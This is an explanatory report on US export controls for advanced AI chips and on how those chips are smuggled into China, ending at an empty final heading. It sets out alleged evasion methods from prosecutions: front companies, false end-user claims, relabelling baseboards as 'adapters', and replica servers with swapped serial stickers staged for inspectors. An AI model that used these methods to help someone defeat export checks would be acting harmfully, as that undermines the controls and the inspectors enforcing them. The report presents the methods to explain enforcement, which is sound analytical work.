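# How restricted AI chips and computing power reach China and North Korea, and the controls meant to stop it

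## Which chips are restricted, and how they are normally sold

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips. North Korea, under far broader US trade restrictions for decades, has no realistic legal way to buy them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Chips and computing power reach both countries anyway. Smugglers move some chips, and data-centre companies pass others on to customers the rules exclude. Chinese developers also rent chips that stay in third countries, and thieves steal hardware and cloud accounts.

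Which of these is illegal depends on the chip, the buyer, the place and the date, because the US government has changed the rules several times. In 2026 it created a legal way to sell China some chips that it had previously blocked, and the Chinese government then added limits of its own.

### What the chips do, and why buyers want so many

An advanced AI chip is a processor that trains or runs AI models and is powerful enough to fall under US export controls. The best known are the H100, the H200 (the same processor with more and faster memory) and the B200 (from the newer Blackwell generation), all made by the American company Nvidia. Its American rival AMD sells comparable chips. These chips can do a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at once, and those operations make up nearly all of a neural network's computation.

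A single chip is of little use to a developer of large models. An H100 can perform roughly a thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second, though a training run might achieve only 40% of that in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a size that the largest models have reached, would take one H100 about 8,000 years, or a hundred thousand of them a month. Large models also do not fit into one chip's memory, so developers split them across many chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. Server makers therefore commonly put eight chips in one machine, and data centres join thousands of these machines with very fast links.

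China has its own AI chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend line. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that they had already cornered the Chinese market. Nvidia's chips still appeal most for training. Developers have years of code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to another chip takes time and reduces performance. Nvidia can also have its chips made in the best factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, while US rules bar Chinese designers of comparable chips from using them. When Beijing prepared to let some H200s in, analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it aimed to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and that self-sufficiency was still the goal.

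### Measuring a chip's power

US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = dense operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. "Dense" excludes the doubled figures that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it performs half as many, about 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 gives the same TPP. Speed is multiplied by bit length so that a manufacturer cannot make a chip look weaker by quoting its speed at a different precision. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one is the chip's TPP.

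To add up different chips, analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100. The simplest way to convert a chip is to divide its TPP by the H100's. The figures below come from the manufacturers' published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | H100e by TPP | US licence policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | 0.15 | Separate licence requirement since April 2025 |
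| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | 1 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | 1 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | 1.3 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 2.3 | Presumption of denial |

The conversion overstates the capacity of some chips and understates that of others. When a trained model answers users, memory bandwidth (how many gigabytes the chip can move to and from its memory each second) often matters more than TPP, because the chip spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, although its TPP is less than a sixth as high. An estimate in H100e is therefore a fair guide to training capacity but a poorer guide to the capacity for running models.

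### How US rules follow a chip abroad

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on goods with both civilian and military uses. They cover exports (shipments out of the United States), reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another), and in-country transfers (changes of user or use inside one foreign country). For example, a company in Singapore that sends an H100 on to Shenzhen is reexporting it, and a company in Shanghai that sells its H100 to another company in the city is making an in-country transfer. Either company may need permission from the US government, even though no American is involved in the transaction.

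The restrictions apply to the item as well as the seller. Goods of US origin remain subject to the EAR wherever they go, and so do many foreign-made ones. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip from a Taiwanese factory can be controlled if its makers used specified US technology, software or equipment. Without that rule, the controls would barely apply to Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. The controls also cover computers that contain the chips, such as a server with an H100 installed.

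Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China and North Korea. The restrictions on advanced chips also apply to Macau, and to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the company operates elsewhere, such as Malaysia or Germany. The Entity List names individual organisations that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and nobody may send them controlled goods without a licence. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of alleged Chinese military companies, but being on it does not by itself bar a company from buying chips.

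A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, with named parties, goods and quantities, and usually with conditions. BIS decides on applications together with other departments, and it publishes in advance how it will treat each class of application. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a licence unless there is a problem, while a presumption of denial means the applicant can expect to be refused. Case-by-case review falls between the two and gives officials the most discretion.

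### The controls from 2022 to 2026

BIS announced the first controls on 7 October 2022. It said that China sought such chips to modernise its military, and that AI models trained on them could improve the design and use of advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance systems. It repeated these reasons a year later (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). When companies complained that they had no time to prepare, BIS replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chips.

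The 2022 test covered chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but nearly the same processing performance, and legally sold them in China for about a year. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed criterion. The new test covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a lower TPP if their performance was high for their area of silicon. The same rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023, extended the licence requirement to several dozen countries from which chips might be re-exported to China. Licence applications for most buyers in these countries had a presumption of approval, but applications for buyers in D:5 countries or Macau, or for companies with parents there, had a presumption of denial.

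Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the new limits. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with Beijing, the Trump administration still imposed a licence requirement on it. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chips left the Chinese market for a time. The administration reversed itself in July, when Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences. In August, President Trump said the government would take 15% of the revenue. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

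The H200 was a much larger concession, since it has more than six times the H20's TPP. After a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025 and months of lobbying by Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into regulation on 15 January 2026. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for buyers in China and Macau only. It did not ease licensing for North Korea or the other D:5 countries. The ceiling is just above AMD's MI325X and far below the B200.

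To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay US customers' orders or divert factory capacity from them. The total computing power (TPP) of a chip model sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have bought of that model since it went on sale. If US customers have bought a million H200s, for example, China and Macau together may receive up to half a million. No military or weapons user, and no one on the Entity List, may receive the chips or use them remotely. The Chinese recipient must describe its know-your-customer (KYC) checks on who its customers are and what they do. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, North Korea and six other places.

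Before the chips are exported, an independent, US-headquartered laboratory must confirm their specifications on US soil, though it may test a sample from each batch. The more lenient review applies only to exports from the United States, while shipments straight from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States to qualify. The arrangement also puts a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

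Under the rule, BIS now judges a Chinese company's licence application for H200s in Shanghai on its merits, but still presumes denial if the company wants to put the same chips in its own data centre in Malaysia. The company can avoid the ownership test by renting from a foreign owner. A further BIS rule, in force since November 2026, addresses data centres that do much of their business with Chinese companies.

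### What China can buy now

Under US rules, chips below the control thresholds can generally be sold to ordinary civilian buyers in China, chips up to the level of the H200 and MI325X need a licence that BIS may well grant, and Blackwell chips are in practice barred. BIS normally keeps licence details confidential, as the law requires, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal power to publish them, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

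The Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China from December 2025 through May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent accounted for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the car maker BYD for 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies. If every approved chip were an H200, the total would be 879,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

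Approval does not mean that the chips have been delivered. The entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In mid-July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia took in $2.4 billion for licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang the week before, announced that shipments had stopped and that the company's forecasts included no more of them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. It came even though the US had earlier approved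 such sales, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026). Caixin interpreted the halt as a sign that the new management was more cautious about China than Huang had been.

Chips sold to China under a US export licence also need Beijing's permission to enter the country, and China has used its import controls to protect the market for domestic chips. In July 2026 it was reportedly ready to admit limited numbers of H200s. By August it was issuing import licences case by case, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent received the first deliveries. James put each company's US licences at up to 100,000 chips. The committee's records give a higher figure for Tencent, 150,000, perhaps because they include AMD's chips. Most of the chips each company was licensed to buy had to stay outside the mainland. For most of them that meant Hong Kong, which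 lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, but Beijing still treats it as a separate customs territory. Under US rules, a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse is therefore already in China, though Beijing does not yet count it as imported. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each on the mainland.

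That figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion covered all of them, each would have cost $4,000. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites an October procurement notice from a Chinese university that priced two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, around $65,000. Scarcity raises the mainland price, but not by a factor of 16. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the sale of much of this stock, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high.

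The buyer in the notice, Northwestern Polytechnical University, is on the Entity List, and the notice did not establish where the cards came from or whether the supplier ever delivered them. By late October, mainland sellers were quoting about three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s. Sales that are legal on paper have clearly not satisfied mainland demand, and as long as Beijing holds back the licensed chips, buyers there still have reason to look for unlicensed ones.

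### From the chip designer to the data centre

Nvidia designs and sells its chips but does not make them, and it delivers only some of them to the companies that will use them. After TSMC makes the processors, much of the supply goes to server builders, which mount the chips in finished machines with memory, cooling and network connections. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE as server builders. A large customer may buy directly from Nvidia or from a server builder. Others buy from resellers, which get their stock from wholesalers called distributors that seldom deal with the final customer. There are only a few big distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Resellers are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world.

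In an ordinary sale to a data centre in Europe, a server builder buys the chips and assembles the machines, a distributor buys a batch, and a local reseller sells some to the data-centre operator and perhaps installs them. If the machines leave the United States on the way, the exporter first files the shipment's details electronically with the government and receives a number as proof. Invoices, a bill of lading or air waybill, and warehouse receipts record the rest of the journey. If the buyer is European-owned and the use is civilian, the sale will usually need no licence. It would need one if the operator's parent company were Chinese, and the reseller is best placed to know that because it deals directly with the operator.

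Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens to chips after a distributor or reseller has sold them on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them, that is, to send them to a place, user or use that the rules forbid. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, not just certainty. A company cannot escape liability by deliberately not finding out, because warning signs in a transaction, known as red flags, oblige the seller to ask questions. But a manufacturer that sold in good faith to a reputable distributor has generally met its legal duty, even if the servers soon end up in China.

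Whoever makes a forbidden sale or shipment is liable, wherever they are. US agencies sum up the principle as "the law follows the goods". A reseller in Singapore or Malaysia that has never done business in the United States still breaks US law if it sends an H100 to China without a licence. BIS can by itself impose civil penalties on a foreign company, but to put someone on trial, the Justice Department needs an indictment and then custody of the defendant, which usually means extradition from the country where that person lives.

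Investigators also have few records to work from. The filings and licence applications that BIS holds show what exporters have shipped over time and to whom, but not what is in a given data centre today, and most buyers have no duty to keep such an inventory for BIS. Once a foreign company owns a chip, tracking it further requires access to that company's books and perhaps a visit to its premises. Avellar and Grunewald consider this impractical without a formal agreement with the foreign government.

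## How smuggled chips travel from a US seller to a buyer in China

To get restricted chips to China, a smuggler must first buy them from a company that would refuse to sell to a Chinese customer. In several small and medium-sized cases, US prosecutors have described how people allegedly did this and then moved the goods across borders. The Supermicro case, the largest so far, allegedly involved similar methods.

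### The cases and their legal status

The fullest record comes from Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation of a smuggling ring with a base in Texas. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Hsu had agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips, but only 1,776 are believed to have reached China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, which took the figure from the plea agreement.

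| Case | Goods | Route | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global (Operation Gatekeeper), Houston | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including failed attempts | Singapore and Hong Kong; later New York-area warehouses and Canada | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025; two other men pleaded not guilty |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s exported; two later exports failed | Malaysia and Thailand | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025; a Tampa man has pleaded guilty |
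| ALX Solutions, near Los Angeles | About 1,600 H100s (Epoch AI's figure) | Singapore and Malaysia | Prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 |
| Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles | Servers worth more than $300 million | Malaysia | Agents arrested the owner on an indictment in October 2026 |
| Singapore fraud case | Servers worth about $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia | Prosecutors charged three men in February 2025 |

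Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing scheduled for 18 February 2026. The other two men in the case, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, were awaiting a jury trial in Houston early in 2026, The Wire China reported. In December 2026, Axelbank's *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* reported that a local man had admitted federal export violations. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five US prosecutions. It mentions guilty pleas, judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence, but doesn't say which case the ruling came from.

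The Justice Department announced Hsu's plea in December 2025, the same day President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council staffer quoted in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*, pointed out that prosecutors must still apply the law as it stood when the exports took place.

### A front company places the order

The US attorney in Houston called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", as Dennis reported in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026). Yet in October 2024 it paid Lenovo, the computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina, $10.8 million for 60 H100 baseboards. These circuit boards each connect up to eight chips, so if all were full, Hao Global bought 480 chips at $22,500 each. Epoch AI values the H100s in other cases at about $25,000 each,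 so the price would not have looked odd.

Janford Realtor, the Tampa company, had an office address and presented itself as a real estate agency. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* quotes Gregory Kehoe, the US attorney there, as calling it "a complete front". Prosecutors say the company never completed a property deal and got its chips from Brian Raymond, a supplier in Alabama, whom they also charged. If they are right, the seller was part of the scheme, and customer checks that depended on him would not have stopped it.

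An honest seller could have asked why an estate agency wanted AI processors, or how Hao Global, a company without assets, could place a $55.6 million order for its next batch. The source of the money was harder for a seller to see. On 15 January 2025, Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. Lenovo was dealing with a customer in Texas, but the banks could see the money arrive from Hong Kong and leave again. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, some of it through accounts in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore.

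The court documents do not indicate that Lenovo took part. The company told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity and paperwork. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, still questioned whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. Sellers would have had less cause to suspect Earthmade Computer, since a technology company has an obvious reason to buy servers.

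### A false end user

Sellers ask who will use advanced chips because the need for a licence can depend on the answer. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the 60 baseboards were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A sale inside the United States is not an export, so the sale Hsu described needed no licence. For the $55.6 million order, which covered 300 baseboards with 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, he named an AI company in Thailand as the user. That answer also avoided the licence requirement, because exports to most buyers in Thailand did not need a licence at the time.

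A real customer for 2,400 of these chips would have had a data centre to put them in. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the 300 servers for this order would need roughly 3 megawatts, plus cooling. Lenovo could have asked for the site's address and evidence of its power supply, or sent someone to visit the site.

In November 2024 an international logistics company collected the first batch of baseboards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. This route was another clue, but Lenovo may not have known where the goods went after they left the centre. The logistics company knew but may never have heard what Hsu had told Lenovo about the end user.

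In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with misleading server suppliers about where the machines would end up. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but lying to a supplier can be fraud under its own law. The servers had gone on from Singapore to Malaysia, and officials said they might contain Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI lists about 5,600 H100s, worth $140 million, under the name of one defendant, Li Ming. It lists another 10,000, worth $250 million, under Aperia, a cloud company linked to the other two men. Both figures equal the dollar value divided by $25,000, so they appear to be estimates based on price rather than counts of actual chips. To win a conviction, prosecutors have to prove that the men deceived the suppliers, but not that anything reached China.

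### Through a third country

For most of the period these cases cover, a US company could send advanced chips to an ordinary buyer in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a licence. According to EconoTimes, the paperwork in one Los Angeles case listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and appeared valid when the goods left. A US customs officer would have had no reason to object to the destination. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer was headquartered in the United States.

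In the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors accuse Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, of using false paperwork and shipping servers through third countries. Dennis describes a route from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China, with $176 million in wire payments. The FBI alleges that Lui sold the equipment to the Chinese government. According to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026), the alleged offences took place in 2023 and 2024, so agents arrested him nearly two years or more after the last of them.

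The Tampa group allegedly sent its chips to other front companies in Malaysia and Thailand. Two exports between October 2024 and January 2025 contained 400 A100s in total, the generation before the H100. Law enforcement disrupted a third and fourth export, The Edge Singapore reported, and Dennis writes that agents stopped 50 H200s. The group received $3.89 million from China. The case was small, since 400 A100s have only about as much computing power as 126 H100s.

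In the ALX Solutions complaint, prosecutors said the company shipped to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia but was paid by companies in Hong Kong and mainland China. Freight forwarders arrange transport for others and have no use for AI processors themselves. When a forwarder is the named recipient and someone in another country pays, a bank or exporter has good reason to ask where the goods will go next. Customs officers see the recipient's name but usually not the payment.

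Officials in the transit country are better placed to spot the next leg. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. Customs authorities in those countries could have found the same pattern in their own records. But C4ADS counted only shipments whose records explicitly mentioned the chips, so it missed any that smugglers declared as something else.

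### New labels and false descriptions

Hsu's early shipment went through without much trouble. In February 2025 he tried to export part of the $55.6 million order through Atlanta, but BIS agents detained it. The shipment had "incorrect and misclassified shipping information", according to court papers CyberScoop obtained. Exporters must describe and classify the goods in every US export declaration, and officers can compare these details with what is in the boxes.

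After Atlanta, Hsu turned to a network of warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that workers there opened the boxes and covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for SANDKYAN, a company that does not exist. Gong, a former IBM engineer who ran an IT business in New York, allegedly directed them through a group chat with 20 to 30 members. One worker told investigators that workers were paid in cash. Investigators found five instances of chips passing through the warehouses this way. The paperwork listed the goods as "adapters", and they went to Canada, probably on their way to China.

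Besides Hsu, a seller in Massachusetts supplied some of the pallets bound for a New Jersey warehouse in the network. Other people whom prosecutors have not charged also took part, according to the court documents.

The adapter description was a weak disguise. An H100 baseboard cost Hao Global $180,000, far more than any ordinary adapter, so declaring the true value would have contradicted the description. Declaring a low value would have contradicted Lenovo's invoice, though a customs officer would not normally see that. Anyone who opened a box could also recognise the board by comparing it with a photograph. But officers can open only a small share of packages, and they are less likely to open one with a dull description.

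The New York operation ended after agents received a tip in early May 2025 about pallets of Nvidia chips in the New Jersey warehouse. They sent in an undercover officer and quietly removed the chips. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them. Someone connected to Fortune Global offered the officer $1 million to return the chips, on condition that a team could inspect them first.

Prosecutors say Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Chinese data-centre company, organised the inspection. He allegedly agreed to tell the inspectors not to say that the goods were going to China. On 27 May, while agents watched on surveillance cameras, the inspectors compared the relabelled boards with pictures of Nvidia's originals. An associate then wired the $1 million to a government-controlled account. The smugglers arrived with three lorries the next day, and agents detained the chips. In all,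 the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

### Into China

A few chips can cross the border in a suitcase. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found a Chinese student who had carried six through Singapore customs for $600, as Semafor recounted. Eight-chip servers are too heavy to carry by hand, so anyone who wants them in quantity needs freight companies and customs papers, which brokers supply. A Singapore broker known as Brother Jiang arranged transport and documents for Chinese customers and avoided large orders to escape notice, according to Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions*.

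Hong Kong is usually the last stop for larger loads before mainland China. The US chip controls apply there too, but it is a busy free port next to Shenzhen. In 2024 a trader showed New York Times reporters evidence of a single $103 million shipment of more than 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips from Hong Kong to the mainland, according to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*.

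Chinese customs officers have no duty to enforce American export controls. They check that importers have paid the tariffs and, since 2026, that those bringing in H200s have Beijing's permission. The last officials with a legal reason to stop a shipment that breaks US controls are therefore usually in the United States, or in a transit country that has decided to help. Taiwan now brings its own cases. In August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a later Blackwell chip, and alleged that 74 of the servers had entered China.

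### The resale market

The trade is fairly open inside China. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online and contacted 25 of them. Many sold a few dozen chips a month. Buyers could usually get their orders within weeks, and some sellers offered complete eight-chip servers for around $300,000. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11 of them. One vendor said companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. An advertisement does not prove that the seller has stock, so these counts are better evidence of how openly people trade than of how much they sell.

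Buying and reselling restricted Nvidia chips in China was legal as of July 2025, according to the Financial Times investigation in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, so the sellers can operate openly. Such a resale can still break US law, but a Shenzhen dealer who stays in China faces little risk from a US indictment.

Epoch AI found that black-market prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. The $103 million shipment from Hong Kong would have cost about $50 million at ordinary prices. A broker who called himself Mike charged a much smaller mark-up on a bigger deal, buying 4,800 chips for $180 million and selling them for $230 million. Premiums change with supply. They had fallen by mid-2024, when more chips were arriving and buyers had stopped panicking, but mainland prices rose steeply again in 2026.

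Some of the buyers are public institutions. C4ADS searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes that had bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without credentials to sell them. Most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. At about $30,000 each, the chips cost little more than they would have outside China, though prices within larger contracts may be unreliable.

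Nvidia told The Wire China that it does not support or repair restricted products, and it called data centres built from smuggled parts "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". This lack of support raises buyers' costs, because chips that run day and night at high temperatures fail fairly often. But Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing restricted Nvidia chips, one of them up to 500 a month. Repairs on that scale suggest that many of these chips are in use.

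Nvidia has sometimes come into contact with the trade without stopping it. A broker called William said his $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances was so large that it triggered a compulsory visit by Nvidia staff, who wanted to see that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI includes the order, for 2,400 chips, in its list of alleged diversion cases. William's account is the only evidence of the visit. Even if it took place, checking the installation would not establish who owned the equipment or where it would be a month later.

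### The Financial Times investigation

The largest published finding about the market came in July 2025, when the Financial Times reported that sellers had moved at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips into China in the roughly three months after Washington restricted the weaker H20 in April. Its reporters examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and interviewed several people with direct knowledge of the deals. In May, Chinese distributors began selling B200s to suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese AI companies. Voice of Nigeria's *Nvidia AI Chips Worth $1B Slip Into China Despite U.S. Ban* reports that distributors from Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces also sold H100s and H200s. The Financial Times called the B200 the most sought-after and most widely available chip on the black market. One dealer, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million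 of the sales.

Contracts are better evidence than advertisements because they name quantities and prices that two parties have agreed on, but they do not prove delivery. The total was also an estimate. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) reported that the contracts showed shipments "estimated to be more than" $1 billion. Nvidia did not offer a competing figure. The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs* reported that the company repeated that building data centres from smuggled products was inefficient.

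Epoch AI estimates that the sales included about 24,000 chips, slightly more than half of them B200s, with the combined computing power of 44,000 H100s. That is about 14 times as many chips and roughly 25 times as much computing power as Hsu's scheme is believed to have delivered over eight months. The comparison suggests that small American front companies supplied only a fraction of the market in that period. Supermicro servers were popular with the dealers, and some of these sales may involve the same machines as the Supermicro indictment, so adding the two totals could count those machines twice.

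## The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

A data-centre company attracts less suspicion than an estate agency when it orders AI servers, because it normally buys servers, often thousands at a time. Prosecutors in Manhattan allege that two such companies helped move Nvidia servers to China, on a far larger scale than the small American front companies. One, called Company-1 in court papers, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server builder. The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Both sets of allegations have been part of a single criminal case since 8 December 2026.

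| Person or company | Role | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Supermicro co-founder, former board member and senior vice president | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Former general manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office | Charged; fugitive |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker | Pleaded guilty in October 2026; awaiting sentence |
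| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Head of a Chinese electronics company | Charged in December 2026; fugitive |
| Supermicro | Server builder | Not charged; says it is cooperating |
| Megaspeed | Cloud company | Not charged; under criminal investigation |

### Orders through a Southeast Asian company

The first charges became public on 19 March 2026, when agents arrested Liaw and Sun. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, summarises the indictment without naming the server builder. The Associated Press' *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026) identifies the company as Supermicro.

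According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at Company-1, a company based in Southeast Asia, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the machines in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The defendants allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to discuss quantities, Chinese delivery locations and how to hide the scheme from Supermicro's compliance staff. Neither they nor Supermicro had a licence to send the servers to China.

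All this would have looked like a normal sale until the servers were moved into different boxes. Sales to most buyers in the region needed no licence then, so the main obstacle was Supermicro's own compliance team. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives gave that team false records showing Company-1 as the end user. Unlike Hsu, the Texas smuggler, who had to deceive Lenovo from outside the company, Liaw and Chang worked for Supermicro and were well placed to know which questions its compliance staff would ask.

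Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors describe the conspiracy as an attempt to divert billions of dollars' worth. They give a separate figure only for shipments between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. If that is right, about a fifth of Company-1's purchases over the two years went to China within a few weeks. The $2.5 billion figure covers all of Company-1's purchases, so using it to estimate total smuggling would assume that every server reached China.

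Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that the indictment lists the B200, H100 and H200 as controlled chips. She dates the start of the alleged scheme to around 2024, while another account of the indictment puts it in October 2023, the month BIS tightened its chip rules.

### Replica servers

Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, enough for more than 8,000 eight-chip machines at about $300,000 each. Prosecutors say the servers had already gone to China, so the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working copies of Supermicro's products, to show visitors where Company-1 was supposedly storing the real ones.

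Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025, and the Justice Department has published photographs of replicas from a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Some of these replicas later stood in a rented warehouse for a Commerce Department inspection. Before the inspectors came, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put them back in Supermicro boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed the two at work. Prosecutors call this second staging an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether it succeeded.

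Replica servers can pass an inspection that only counts machines and reads their labels, but not one in which the inspector picks a few servers and has them switched on. Leaving thousands of servers in their boxes was also a warning sign, because advanced chips lose value quickly as newer ones come out and a data-centre company earns nothing from servers in a warehouse. An honest customer would have needed a good reason to leave them packed.

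### The pleas and Supermicro's position

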